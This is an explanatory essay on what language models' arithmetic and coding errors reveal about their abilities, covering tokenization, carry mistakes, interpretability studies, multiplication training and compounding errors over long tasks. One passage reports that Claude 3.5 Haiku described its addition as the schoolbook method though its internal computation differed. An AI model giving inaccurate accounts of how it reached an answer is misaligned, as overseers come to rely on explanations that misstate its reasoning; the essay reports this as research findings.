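# What language models' errors in arithmetic and code show about their general capabilities

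## The question and the background it needs

Large language models are computer programs that learn to predict how text continues by training on very large amounts of it. Companies sell them as chatbots and programming assistants, and mathematicians use them in research. The models can prove hard theorems and write large programs, but they also make mistakes on work that most people find easy. A model may add two long numbers wrongly, miscount the letters in a word, or produce code that crashes the first time someone runs it. Some researchers take these mistakes as a sign that the models' abilities are shallower than they look, while others consider them oddities with little bearing on what the models do elsewhere.

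Two events in November 2026 illustrate the disagreement. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 24 November, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues published *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of elementary questions that even the best models still occasionally failed, mostly when the question involved a picture.

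### From failure to weakness, from success to strength

People draw two inferences from facts like these. The first is that a system that cannot add reliably does not really understand mathematics, and probably not much else. The second is that a system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis must be good at reasoning in general.

Inferring that a model is generally weak from its failures is persuasive because of our experience with people. People learn to add long before they learn to prove theorems, and a mathematician who could not add would be very strange. In *AI-rithmetic*, a study of how leading models add, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) write that the two skills are related and strongly ordered in humans, with arithmetic as part of the foundation. They don't think this order has to hold for a machine, and they see no contradiction in a model that does well at advanced mathematics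 and badly at sums. They conclude only that current models have considerable weaknesses that nobody can fully anticipate.

A language model can solve problems that people find hard and still fail at easy ones of the same kind. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. The model then solved 2,998 of 3,000 scrambled boards that were not in its training data. It failed on a board one move from finished, ending with an attempt to slide a tile that could not move. The explanation lies in the training boards, which Bhatia scrambled at random. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of its solution, so the million starting boards quite possibly included no easy ones.

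The model clearly lacked the general method, because anyone with the method can finish a board that is one move from done. But an observer who saw only that failure and concluded that the model would be hopeless on hard boards would have been almost entirely wrong. Researchers call a model's capabilities jagged when it succeeds at hard tasks and fails at some that people find easy.

The inference from success in mathematics to general capability has commercial as well as intellectual backers. Jeremy Avigad directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University. He told Quanta Magazine, in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), that companies are interested because they see the precision of mathematics, combined with the insights of machine learning, as the key to general intelligence. In *Solving maths won’t solve intelligence*, Kucharski describes several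 start-ups as pitching the idea that mastering mathematical reasoning means mastering intelligence. He disputes this, pointing out that Enlightenment thinkers already tried to put mathematics at the centre of human knowledge.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who expects the methods behind the proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", in which he includes AI research. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims made for language models, had been more doubtful in October, when OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the system might be a real step toward general intelligence, or might work only in a domain where a computer can check every answer.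 OpenAI had disclosed too little about its procedure to tell which. Both writers link the success to checkable answers, but they differ over how much of the rest of the world can be checked in the same way.

Both inferences, in their simple forms, depend on abilities going together in a model much as they do in a person. They lead to opposite conclusions about the models of late 2026, so at least one of them, and perhaps both, needs qualifying. The mathematical results do seem to show that "stochastic parrot", a dismissive label for language models from 2021, is a poor description of a system that helps to find a new proof. Aaronson (2026) makes this point through the ironic title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The results are still far from showing that the models are strong in every area.

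### Why researchers reach for sums and programs

A sum has one right answer, which a computer can check instantly, whereas two teachers may disagree about an essay. New sums are also easy to generate. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ ordered pairs of twenty-digit numbers, so a tester who picks a pair at random can be confident that the model never saw that sum in training. The tester can also make sums harder by making them longer. Bie and colleagues gave each model 100 random additions at every length from 1 to 100 digits, 10,000 in all. Results at different lengths are easy to compare because the schoolbook method stays the same and a longer sum only requires more steps.

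Programming is less convenient to test than arithmetic. Many different programs can do the same job correctly, so testers run the code and check what it does. For example, a function that sorts lists should return 1, 2, 3 when given 3, 1, 2. Good programming tasks are also harder to invent than sums, and a short program can be much harder to write than a long one. Testers use programming tasks mainly because the answers can still be checked automatically.

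Automatic marking also makes it harder to infer a model's strength from its success. When a computer can mark answers without human help, developers can generate practice problems in bulk and train on them, a possibility Marcus raised about OpenAI's results. High scores in mathematics and code may therefore partly reflect how well these subjects suit training.

### How a model arrives at an answer

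*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), a study of addition in language models, uses 147 + 291 = 438 as an example.

A model reads and writes text in tokens, chunks that it handles as single units. Bie and colleagues describe how GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, splits a string of digits into groups of three from the left, so 147 is one token and 12345 becomes 123 followed by 45. A common word may also be a single token. Spelling can be difficult for a model because its input doesn't contain the letters themselves, so it has to have learned which letters a token stands for.

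To produce each token the model performs one forward pass, a fixed amount of computation. Suppose a model writes its answer one digit at a time. The first forward pass has to yield the 4 of 438. But the hundreds column holds only 1 + 2 = 3, and the missing 1 comes from the tens column, where 4 + 9 = 13. The model must allow for that carry before it has written anything about the tens. If it writes a 3 instead, the 3 stays on the page. (A model with three-digit tokens has to get the whole of 438 out of a single pass.)

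A chain of thought spreads the work over more tokens. Before answering "438", the model writes something like "7 + 1 = 8; 4 + 9 = 13, so write 3 and carry 1; 1 + 2 + 1 = 4". Each token gets its own forward pass, and later passes can use the tokens that earlier ones produced. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), users can elicit this either by showing the model a few examples with their intermediate steps or by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question.

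Reasoning models don't need such prompting, because their developers have trained them to write a long chain of thought before answering. A reasoning model given 147 + 291 might add the numbers column by column to get 438, subtract 291 from 438 to check that the result is 147, and then answer.

In a tool call, the model uses another program to do the calculation. It writes a request such as `print(147 + 291)`, a code interpreter runs the line and returns 438, and the model copies the number into its reply. *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (2022) already compared the performance of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on additions of up to 30 digits with no intermediate steps, with written steps, and with programs it could call.

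### What exactly failed, or succeeded

Arguments about models' errors often go wrong because people are discussing different things, such as capability and reliability. Capability is what a model can do at least some of the time under good conditions. Reliability is how consistently it gives correct output across repeated runs and close variants of a task. A model that gets a certain twenty-digit sum right in nine runs out of ten has the capability, but it isn't reliable enough to run a payroll unchecked. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) draw a similar distinction between tasks on which a model fails decisively and tasks on which it appears to do well but does so inconsistently. A screenshot of one wrong answer could come from either kind of task.

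A bare model can also be confused with a system that has tools. Kelly and colleagues gave the models no outside tools, so that the results would reflect the model alone. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that a gifted mathematician guided the work on the Riemann proof for months, and the proof was in a form that a computer could check line by line. The November contrast therefore compares errors by models working alone with a success by a model, a person and a proof checker working together.

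Marcus concludes that artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people at everything, has not arrived, because if it had, the model would not have needed a human guide. That seems right, but the need for a guide is weaker evidence of how strong the model's own contribution was, since human mathematicians also rely on colleagues and software and nobody thinks less of their ability for it.

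### GPT-3's sums, and errors that come back

People have judged language models by their arithmetic since at least GPT-3. OpenAI's paper introducing the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), includes ten arithmetic tasks with 2,000 random problems each, and only an exactly correct answer counted. After seeing some worked examples, the model got every two-digit addition right and 80.2 percent of the three-digit ones, but only about a quarter of the four-digit ones and a tenth of the five-digit ones. On four-digit addition, it scored 4.0 percent with no examples, 14.0 percent with one and 25.5 percent with several, so even then a low score could partly reflect how the tester had put the question.

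In 2020 the results looked like good news, though a reader today might see a machine that cannot add five-digit numbers. The next largest version of the model had 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), against GPT-3's 175 billion. It got two-digit sums right only half the time and could do almost nothing harder, and some early readers took the jump as a hint that larger models pick up general reasoning. To check whether GPT-3 had merely memorised its answers, OpenAI's researchers searched the training text for their three-digit problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. They also looked at the wrong answers and found that GPT-3 often forgot to carry a 1. They took this as a sign that it was attempting the calculation, since a memorised table would not produce that kind of error.

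The search covered only two ways of writing a sum, so it could have missed sums written in other ways. A later survey, *Language Model Behavior* (2023), reports that models' arithmetic is much better on numbers that are common in text, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they use a general procedure for adding. But *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) reports that GPT-2, GPT-3's smaller predecessor, reached high accuracy on the four- and five-digit problems GPT-3 had failed on, after being trained on numbers split into separate digits. GPT-3's difficulty with five-digit problems was therefore not due to a limit on what models of this type can do.

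Bie and colleagues found that models far more capable than GPT-3 still make carrying mistakes, which made up most of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model of 2025. An error can persist in two senses. It may recur when someone asks one model the same question again, or it may recur in successive models. Bhatia's puzzle model shows the first kind of persistence. Bhatia always played the move to which the model gave the highest probability, and the model gave its initial wrong moves a probability of more than 97 percent, so it will lose on the same easy board every time. But a new model trained with some easy boards mixed in might well not make the mistake. Carrying mistakes have appeared in models released years apart, but Bie and colleagues found that within a single model they behave largely like independent accidents. If that is right, a second attempt at the same sum will often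 succeed.

An error that one model makes repeatedly is evidence about that model, but the next release may not make it. A claim that language models in general can never do something requires evidence that the same errors recur in successive models, and a reason to expect them in future ones.

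## Why language models make arithmetic mistakes

### Writing the answer from the wrong end

To add 4718293 and 2645108, a person with a pencil starts on the right, where 3 + 8 = 11, writes a 1, carries a 1 and moves left. By the time they write the 7 at the front of the answer, 7363401, they have dealt with every carry.

GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, so it receives 4718293 + 2645108 as 471, 829, 3 and 264, 510, 8. It has to write 736, 340 and 1, in that order. The two leading groups add up to only 735, so the first token will be wrong unless the model accounts for a carry from further right. That carry is fairly easy to predict here, since 829 + 510 is far above 1,000. But if the second number were 2641708, the middle groups would be 829 and 170, which add up to 999, and the first token would depend on whether 3 + 8 reaches ten. In a longer sum, a run of nines can make the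 first digit of the answer depend on the last digits of the numbers being added.

The groups in the answer can also fail to line up with the groups in the question. If the first number were 8718293, the total would be 11363401, which is one digit longer than either number, and the model would have to write it as 113, 634 and 01. The 6 in 634 comes from the leading groups of the question, and the 34 comes from the middle ones.

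The schoolbook method takes more steps for longer numbers, but a forward pass has the same number of steps regardless of their length. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, describes this problem for the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. A transformer can draw on every position in its input at once, but it has only a fixed number of layers to process them. A chain of thought partly compensates for this, but a model that must answer immediately has only the forward passes that produce the answer.

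### Ten thousand sums for each model

*AI-rithmetic*, published in February 2026 by Bie and colleagues, all at Google, measures how often leading models make mistakes in addition. They gave every model the same 10,000 random sums, with numbers of 1 to 100 digits, in the form "What is A + B? Write just the answer." The marking was fairly generous. They ignored commas and surrounding words, and if a reply contained several numbers, only one had to be correct, though it had to match the answer exactly. They also tried other wordings, but none did significantly better.

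The models tested were Claude Opus 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemma 3 27B. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also tested with the ability to run code, and did much better. Without code, every model's accuracy fell well below 100 percent as the numbers got longer, and most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. GPT-5 did fairly well, with accuracy between roughly 70 and 100 percent across all the lengths tested. The decline was uneven, and models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on slightly shorter ones.

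Whether 70 percent is bad depends on the comparison. A pocket calculator with enough digits would get everything right, and Bie and colleagues judge the models by that standard. But few people could write down the sum of two 100-digit numbers from left to right with no working.

It's also unclear how much working the models did before answering. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models, and "Write just the answer" restricts only the final reply, not the chain of thought before it. Bie and colleagues don't report the reasoning settings they used. Their results therefore show how often these models gave a wrong sum under a natural instruction, but not whether the errors occurred in a single forward pass or during a longer calculation. All of the models date from 2024 or 2025, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

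### Shifted numbers and missed carries

The wrong answers are more informative than the scores, because most of them fit one of two patterns. Bie and colleagues illustrate one of these, misalignment, with 555555 + 123456, which should give 679011. In a misalignment error the model adds the numbers as if one of them had extra zeros at the end:

| What the model in effect adds | Result | How the wrong answer begins |
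|---|---|---|
| 5555550 + 123456 | 5679006 | 567900 |
| 55555500 + 123456 | 55678956 | 556789 |
| 555555 + 1234560 | 1790115 | 179011 |
| 555555 + 12345600 | 12901155 | 129011 |

They counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched a sum with the numbers shifted by up to ten places. They didn't require more than six matching digits because models tend to make further errors as they go on. A random answer would pass this test about once in 50,000 times, so few of the matches can be coincidences. An answer like 5679006 is more than eight times too big because the model added the wrong pair of numbers, but it did nearly all of that addition correctly.

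The other pattern is the close-carry error, a mistake about whether to carry a 1 from a column that totals 9 or 10, counting any carry into it. Both cases occur in 555555 + 123456, which equals 679011. The hundreds column is 5 + 4 plus a carried 1, which makes 10, and a model that fails to carry from it writes 678011. The thousands column is 5 + 3 plus a carried 1, which makes 9, and a model that carries from it anyway starts its answer with 68. Bie and colleagues looked only at the first wrong digit from the left, and counted the error as a close-carry error if that digit was off by one in the direction that such a mistake would produce.

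Misaligned numbers and mistakes in close carries together account for 92.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's, 62.9 percent of GPT-5's and 55.6 percent of Gemma's, the lowest share. Claude Opus 4.1 mostly got close carries wrong, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. Some models also gave answers at least 1.5 times as long as the correct one, occasionally thousands of digits long.

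These labels describe what the answers look like and don't prove what happened inside the model. Still, random off-by-one errors are unlikely to explain the close-carry pattern. The wrong digits cluster heavily next to columns that add up to 9 or 10, whereas random errors would appear next to columns of every total.

The earlier *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) seems to contradict this, since it found no clear relation between the number of carries in a problem and a model's accuracy. But most carries come from columns that aren't close to the cutoff of 10. A column that adds up to 17 clearly carries a 1, so the total number of carries may be a poor measure of how many risky ones a sum contains.

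### What tokens have to do with it

GPT-5 was more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three digits. A 12-digit number fills four three-digit tokens exactly, while a 13-digit number leaves one digit in a fifth token. That extra digit changes the place value of every earlier token. In 471829 the token 471 stands for 471 thousands, but in 4718293 it stands for 471 ten-thousands. This shift could cause a model to misalign digits, and misalignment was GPT-5's main type of error.

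GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 showed the same period-of-three pattern in their misalignment errors. GPT-4o uses three-digit tokens, and Anthropic's token-counting tool suggests that Claude Opus 4.1 does too. The Gemini and Gemma models, which apparently tokenize digits one at a time, showed no such pattern. Numbers typically shifted by three places in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 and by one place in the Google models, which is one token in each case.

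Single-digit tokens might not fix the problem, since the models that use them made more misalignment errors overall. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may help a model keep numbers lined up, but that mixing token lengths may undo part of this benefit. However, they compared whole models, which differ in many ways besides their tokens.

Singh and Strouse came closer to an experiment by changing the tokens while keeping the same model. They added separators to the numbers so that the groups of three digits ran from the right, as in 4,718,293, and GPT-4's accuracy improved. With the usual grouping from the left, they found that on problems where the lengths didn't match, the model always got the fourth digit wrong, which is where the second token of the answer begins. They took this pattern as a hint of some underlying procedure, because a model that was vaguely recalling similar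 sums would be unlikely to fail so regularly.

### Inside the model

Interpretability researchers look for such procedures directly, by examining a network's internal values while it works. In patching, one of their main techniques, they run the model on one problem, store the values at some point in the network, and insert them at the same point while the model works on a different problem. If the answer changes accordingly, that part of the network affects the answer.

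Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, applied patching to four openly available models, including Meta's Llama3-8B. Their running example is 226 − 68 = 158. One neuron is highly active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the probability of every answer in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as one of the input numbers lying in a certain range. No single rule is precise enough to give the answer, but many of them favour 158, and together they can make it more probable than nearby numbers. The researchers matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to simple rules like these. They call this set of rules a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither follow a general algorithm nor look up memorised answers.

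Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more orderly structure in similar models. They tested three models on adding all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got between 77 and 98 percent of the sums right. Nine quantities describe the models' internal representation of each number *a* well: *a* itself, and cos(2π*a*/T) and sin(2π*a*/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. As *a* increases, each cosine and sine pair goes round a circle once every T numbers, and combining this circle with *a* itself makes a helix.

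Adding then means turning the hands. For 36 + 59, the clock with ten positions starts at 6 and moves on by 9 to reach 5, the last digit of the answer. The clock with a hundred positions moves from 36 to 95. In principle that clock would be enough, but a small error in its hand's position would give 94 or 96, and the faster clocks can help determine which number is right. When Kantamneni and Tegmark patched only their nine-quantity description into the model, the effect was nearly the same as patching in the complete internal state. This is good evidence that the model uses something like that description. The description worked less well for some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5.

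The two accounts may be less opposed than they look, since a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 could be detecting part of a circle. But Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as one part of a more complicated mechanism. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still calls a unified understanding of how models do arithmetic an open problem.

A periodic pattern in a model's representations of numbers is weak evidence that the model can calculate with it. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including word representations that predate large language models. The same periods appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text, which involves no learned arithmetic. The researchers then trained several networks on the same text and tested whether a simple classifier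 could read a number's last digit from its representation. The classifier could do this for a transformer but did no better than chance for an LSTM, an older type of network. Yet the LSTM had the stronger periodic signal. Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence is stronger because when they changed the pattern, the model's answers changed too.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a similar mixture of methods in the company's own Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model uses several paths at once. One path estimates the sum at around 92. Another finds the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

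The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the schoolbook method and isn't what they had observed. Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do sums without any such guide. The company is frank about the limits of the method, which captures only a fraction of the model's computation and may introduce artefacts of its own. Even so, the mismatch is a good reason not to treat a model's description of its arithmetic as a report of how it did the arithmetic. (Working that a model writes before its answer is a different matter, since the later tokens can depend on it.)

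### Why close carries are risky

Nikankin and colleagues, like Kantamneni and Tegmark, studied only short problems in which every number fits into one token, so the model produces the answer in a single forward pass. Anthropic's example, 36 + 59, is just as short. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, come closer to studying the errors that Bie and colleagues counted. They gave 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers to Qwen3-4B, a small open model that reads digits one at a time, and examined its internal state at each digit of the answer.

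Wen and colleagues propose that the model finds a carry by estimating the value of the columns to the right, with a little random error, and then rounding the estimate down. Take 123 + 392 + 136 = 651, where the model begins with the hundreds digit. The hundreds column adds up to 5, the tens to 14 and the units to 11. Measured in hundreds, the tens and units are worth 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51. The true carry is this number rounded down, which is 1, so the first digit is 5 + 1 = 6.

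If so, mistakes should be more likely when the quantity is close to a whole number. A slightly wrong estimate does no harm at 1.51, but at 1.02 it can easily drop below 1 and lose the carry. The errors did follow this pattern, with peaks around whole numbers and very few mistakes halfway between them. The best fit put the typical random error at about 0.05. With that value, the formula gives roughly a 16 percent chance of a mistake when the true quantity is 1.05, and practically none at 1.5.

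This matches the definition of a close carry exactly. When two numbers are added, a neighbouring column that comes to 10 puts the quantity between 1.0 and 1.1, and one that comes to 9 puts it between 0.9 and 1.0. Bie and colleagues found, without looking inside them, that large commercial models make errors at these columns. Wen and colleagues offer an explanation based on the internal workings of a much smaller model. It isn't yet known whether that explanation applies to the large models. Wen and colleagues expect something similar in models with multi-digit tokens but haven't shown it. *The Lookahead Limitation*, which also studied smaller models, attributes the errors to the difficulty of anticipating carries that cause further carries.

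Wen and colleagues also tested their account by pushing the model's internal state in the direction that corresponds to a larger carry. The digit the model wrote went up by one. A smaller push was enough when the state was already near a boundary, as the account predicts.

They then used simple classifiers to read the column total and the estimated carry from the model's internal state, and a program replaced the digit the model was about to write if it didn't fit. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3 to 89.6 percent. Using the true carry instead of the estimate raised it to 96 percent, whereas using the true column total helped much less, so estimating the carry seems to be the main weakness. The correction fixed about 30 percent of the wrong digits, or 44 percent in a version that also made more of the correct digits wrong. These results support the researchers' conclusion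 that the model often holds the right information and fails only in turning it into a digit for some errors, but the classifiers couldn't recover the correct digit for most.

### Multiplication without working

Multiplication is harder, because a single digit of the answer can depend on several products. In 12 × 34, the units digit is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column is 1 × 4 plus 2 × 3, which makes 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds column is 1 × 3 plus the carried 1, which makes 4, and the answer is 408. When both numbers have four digits, a middle column has up to four products to add, plus a carry that depends on all the columns to its right.

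In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small two-layer transformer from scratch on 80,800 four-digit multiplications. They wrote all numbers with the units digit first, so the model never had to guess a carry in advance. It got about 81 percent of the individual digits right, but only about 1 percent of the products. It learned the digits near the two ends of the answer but never the four in the middle. A twelve-layer network did no better.

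A second two-layer network learned the task perfectly. Its training examples at first included the working, such as 48 + 360 = 408 for 12 × 34. The researchers then removed the working a few tokens at a time until only the question and answer remained. By then the network could multiply without writing out any steps. The researchers found that its first layer computed products of pairs of digits and stored them at earlier positions in the text, where the second layer could retrieve them. They could also read the running total for each column, such as the 10 in the tens column of 12 × 34, from its internal state much more accurately than from that of the failed network.

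Bai and colleagues therefore tried a simpler remedy. They went back to training without any working, but added an objective that rewarded the network for predicting the running total at each digit. The two-layer network then reached 99 percent accuracy. It had always been big enough for the task, but had lacked a training signal that led it to the right method. When the only signal came from the digits of the answer, training got stuck at a partial solution. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their added objective is specific to multiplication, and only speculate that more general remedies exist.

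The University of Chicago's article about the study, *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, makes the result sound broader than it is. It says that even state-of-the-art systems fail at four-digit multiplication, and that a model without a way to store intermediate results gets stuck however large it is. But the experiments compared networks with two and twelve layers, both tiny by current standards. The paper cites a model with two billion parameters that reached 95 percent accuracy after training on the task, and notes that some recent commercial models solve such problems, possibly with the help of tools.

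Wei also disputes the diagnosis of Bai and colleagues, who blame the need to connect distant digits. In long multiplication on paper, every step involves only neighbouring digits. Wei arranged the products of all pairs of digits in a grid and trained a network with just 321 parameters to repeat one local rule for as many steps as the numbers required. After training on binary numbers of at most six digits, the network got every tested product right, for numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits. Wei concludes that multiplication itself doesn't need long-range connections, and that the need arises when a transformer multiplies numbers written as a line of text.

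The network did have a lot of help, because the grid already contained every product of two digits and training supplied the correct next state at each step. Transformers given the same grid learned the single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids. The experiment therefore doesn't offer a way to fix a language model, but it undermines the idea that multiplication is a demanding test of reasoning, since a tiny network can do it with the right layout and enough steps.

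Neither study tested a large model that writes out its working, which would remove the obstacle that Bai and colleagues identified. Their failed network had to keep every product and running total inside a few layers. A model that writes 48, 360 and 408 has put the intermediate results into the text, where later forward passes can read them. So it can't be inferred from the 1 percent that a reasoning model will fail at four-digit multiplication, or from the 99 percent that it will be reliable. Written working replaces one hard step with many easy ones, but the model still has to copy each digit correctly, keep the columns lined up and get every carry right.

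## How small error rates grow over long tasks, and what scale changes

### One percent, many times over

Suppose a model writes out a long multiplication in 100 steps and has a 1 percent chance of getting each step wrong. If one wrong step spoils the answer, the model needs 100 correct steps in a row. The chance of that is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. For 500 steps, it is below 1 percent.

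In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that language models are a dead end because their errors compound. In his lecture slides, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), *e* is the probability that any given token puts the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which falls exponentially as *n* grows. LeCun calls this "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was still calling such models doomed in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

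The algebra is correct, so any dispute must be about the assumptions. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in his Lex Fridman Podcast interview (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

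### Close carries as a test case

Addition without written working is a good test of the argument because the model can't go back and correct a wrong digit. Bie and colleagues compared their results with a hypothetical model that gets every ordinary column right but makes a mistake at each close carry independently with probability *e*. They selected the sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically had about 75 digits, and chose *e* for each real model so that the hypothetical model failed on the same share of these sums.

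The test was then to see where the first mistake occurred. If coin tosses decided the mistakes, the first would occur most often at the first close carry and slightly less often at each later one. The real models mostly followed this pattern closely, especially Gemma 3 27B. Several made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last close carry, which fits their generally better accuracy on the final digits of a sum.

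In a sum of two random numbers, about 19 percent of columns add up to 9 or 10, so a 40-digit sum has about 7.6 close carries. If the model gets each one wrong 2 percent of the time, it gets the whole sum right with probability 0.98 to the power 7.6, or about 86 percent. If all 40 columns were equally risky, the figure would be 45 percent. The *n* in LeCun's formula should therefore be the number of risky steps, which can be much smaller than the length of the answer.

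The coin-toss model leaves out misalignment, which makes nearly every digit wrong at once. It also can't explain why GPT-5 does better when the number of digits is a multiple of three, since (1 − *e*)ⁿ never rises as sums get longer. The test stops at the first mistake in each answer, so it doesn't show whether one mistake makes the next more likely. It also doesn't show whether the same column would go wrong again on a second attempt.

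Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, apply a similar idea to text in general. They propose that most tokens carry almost no risk of error and a few key tokens carry most of it. They cite a measurement that only about 9 percent of tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context. A text of 1,000 tokens would then have about 90 key ones. If each key token had a 1 percent error rate, the chance of getting all 90 right would be 40 percent. If all 1,000 tokens had that error rate, the chance of getting them all right would be 0.004 percent.

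That is a big improvement, but the decline is still exponential. It stops being exponential only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, which Arbuzov and colleagues assume but don't measure. If key tokens stayed at 9 percent of the text, the decline would still be exponential. Close carries also make up a constant share of the columns, about a fifth at any length, so the chance of a correct sum keeps shrinking towards zero, though more slowly than under LeCun's formula applied to every digit.

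### Small gains in accuracy, large gains in length

The formula looks less gloomy when the question is how long a task a model can complete. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call the probability of getting one step right *p*, the step accuracy. A model completes *H* steps with probability *p* multiplied by itself *H* times. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate *s* and taking logarithms gives the horizon length:

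*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

Rounded to whole steps, the formula gives these horizons:

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

A short test would barely distinguish a model with 99 percent accuracy per step from one with 99.9 percent, but the second can complete tasks ten times as long. Progress can therefore seem to be slowing on short tests while the length of task that models can handle keeps growing quickly, which is the illusion the paper's title refers to.

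METR, an organisation that tests AI models on long tasks, had estimated that the length of software tasks that leading models complete half the time was doubling every seven months. Sinha and colleagues point out that such growth requires only shrinking gains in accuracy per step. To go from 64 steps to 128 at a 50 percent success rate, a model must raise its accuracy per step from 98.9 to 99.5 percent. The next doubling requires about half that gain. Shrinking gains per step are therefore compatible with exponential growth in task length, though the calculation assumes equal, independent steps, which real software projects may not have.

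The table is less encouraging for anyone who needs reliability. A model that gets through 693 steps half the time can manage only about 10 if the user will accept no more than one failure in a hundred. (The zero-error horizon is stricter still, since it allows no failures at all up to a given problem size.)

### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues also tested how real models behave over many steps, using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns whole numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 50 and "grape" is −12, the correct total is 50 after "apple" and 38 after "grape".

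Seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, did this task without showing any working. All but the two smallest almost always got the first turn right. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A constant step accuracy would have to be about 95.5 percent or lower to produce that, so the model's near-perfect accuracy on the first turn clearly didn't last.

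Larger models kept going for considerably longer. The prompt supplied everything the task needed, so extra knowledge can't explain the difference. Combining several parallel answers didn't bring the same gain, so the larger models' advantage is hard to reproduce by asking a smaller one repeatedly.

To find out why accuracy dropped, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier replies. They marked a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. After 100 turns of correct history, the models were less accurate than at the start, so a long conversation in itself lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as more of the totals in the history were wrong. The researchers call this effect of past errors self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will tend to continue an error-filled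 text with more errors. Models with over 200 billion parameters handled a long correct history almost perfectly, but they were still less accurate after a history of mistakes.

Self-conditioning violates the assumption that errors are independent, but it can't make a flawless run less likely, because the history contains no mistakes until the model makes one. The rapid fall in flawless runs must have another cause, such as the growing length of the conversation. Self-conditioning matters when partly correct work has value, or when the model can still correct its mistakes.

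Reasoning made a large difference. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong totals as after a history of correct ones. This may be because their training rewarded them for solving tasks, which could weaken the tendency to follow errors with more errors. The setup also removed their earlier chains of thought from the conversation, and their new chains of thought didn't refer back to earlier totals. Removing old turns also helped models without reasoning, but asking them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

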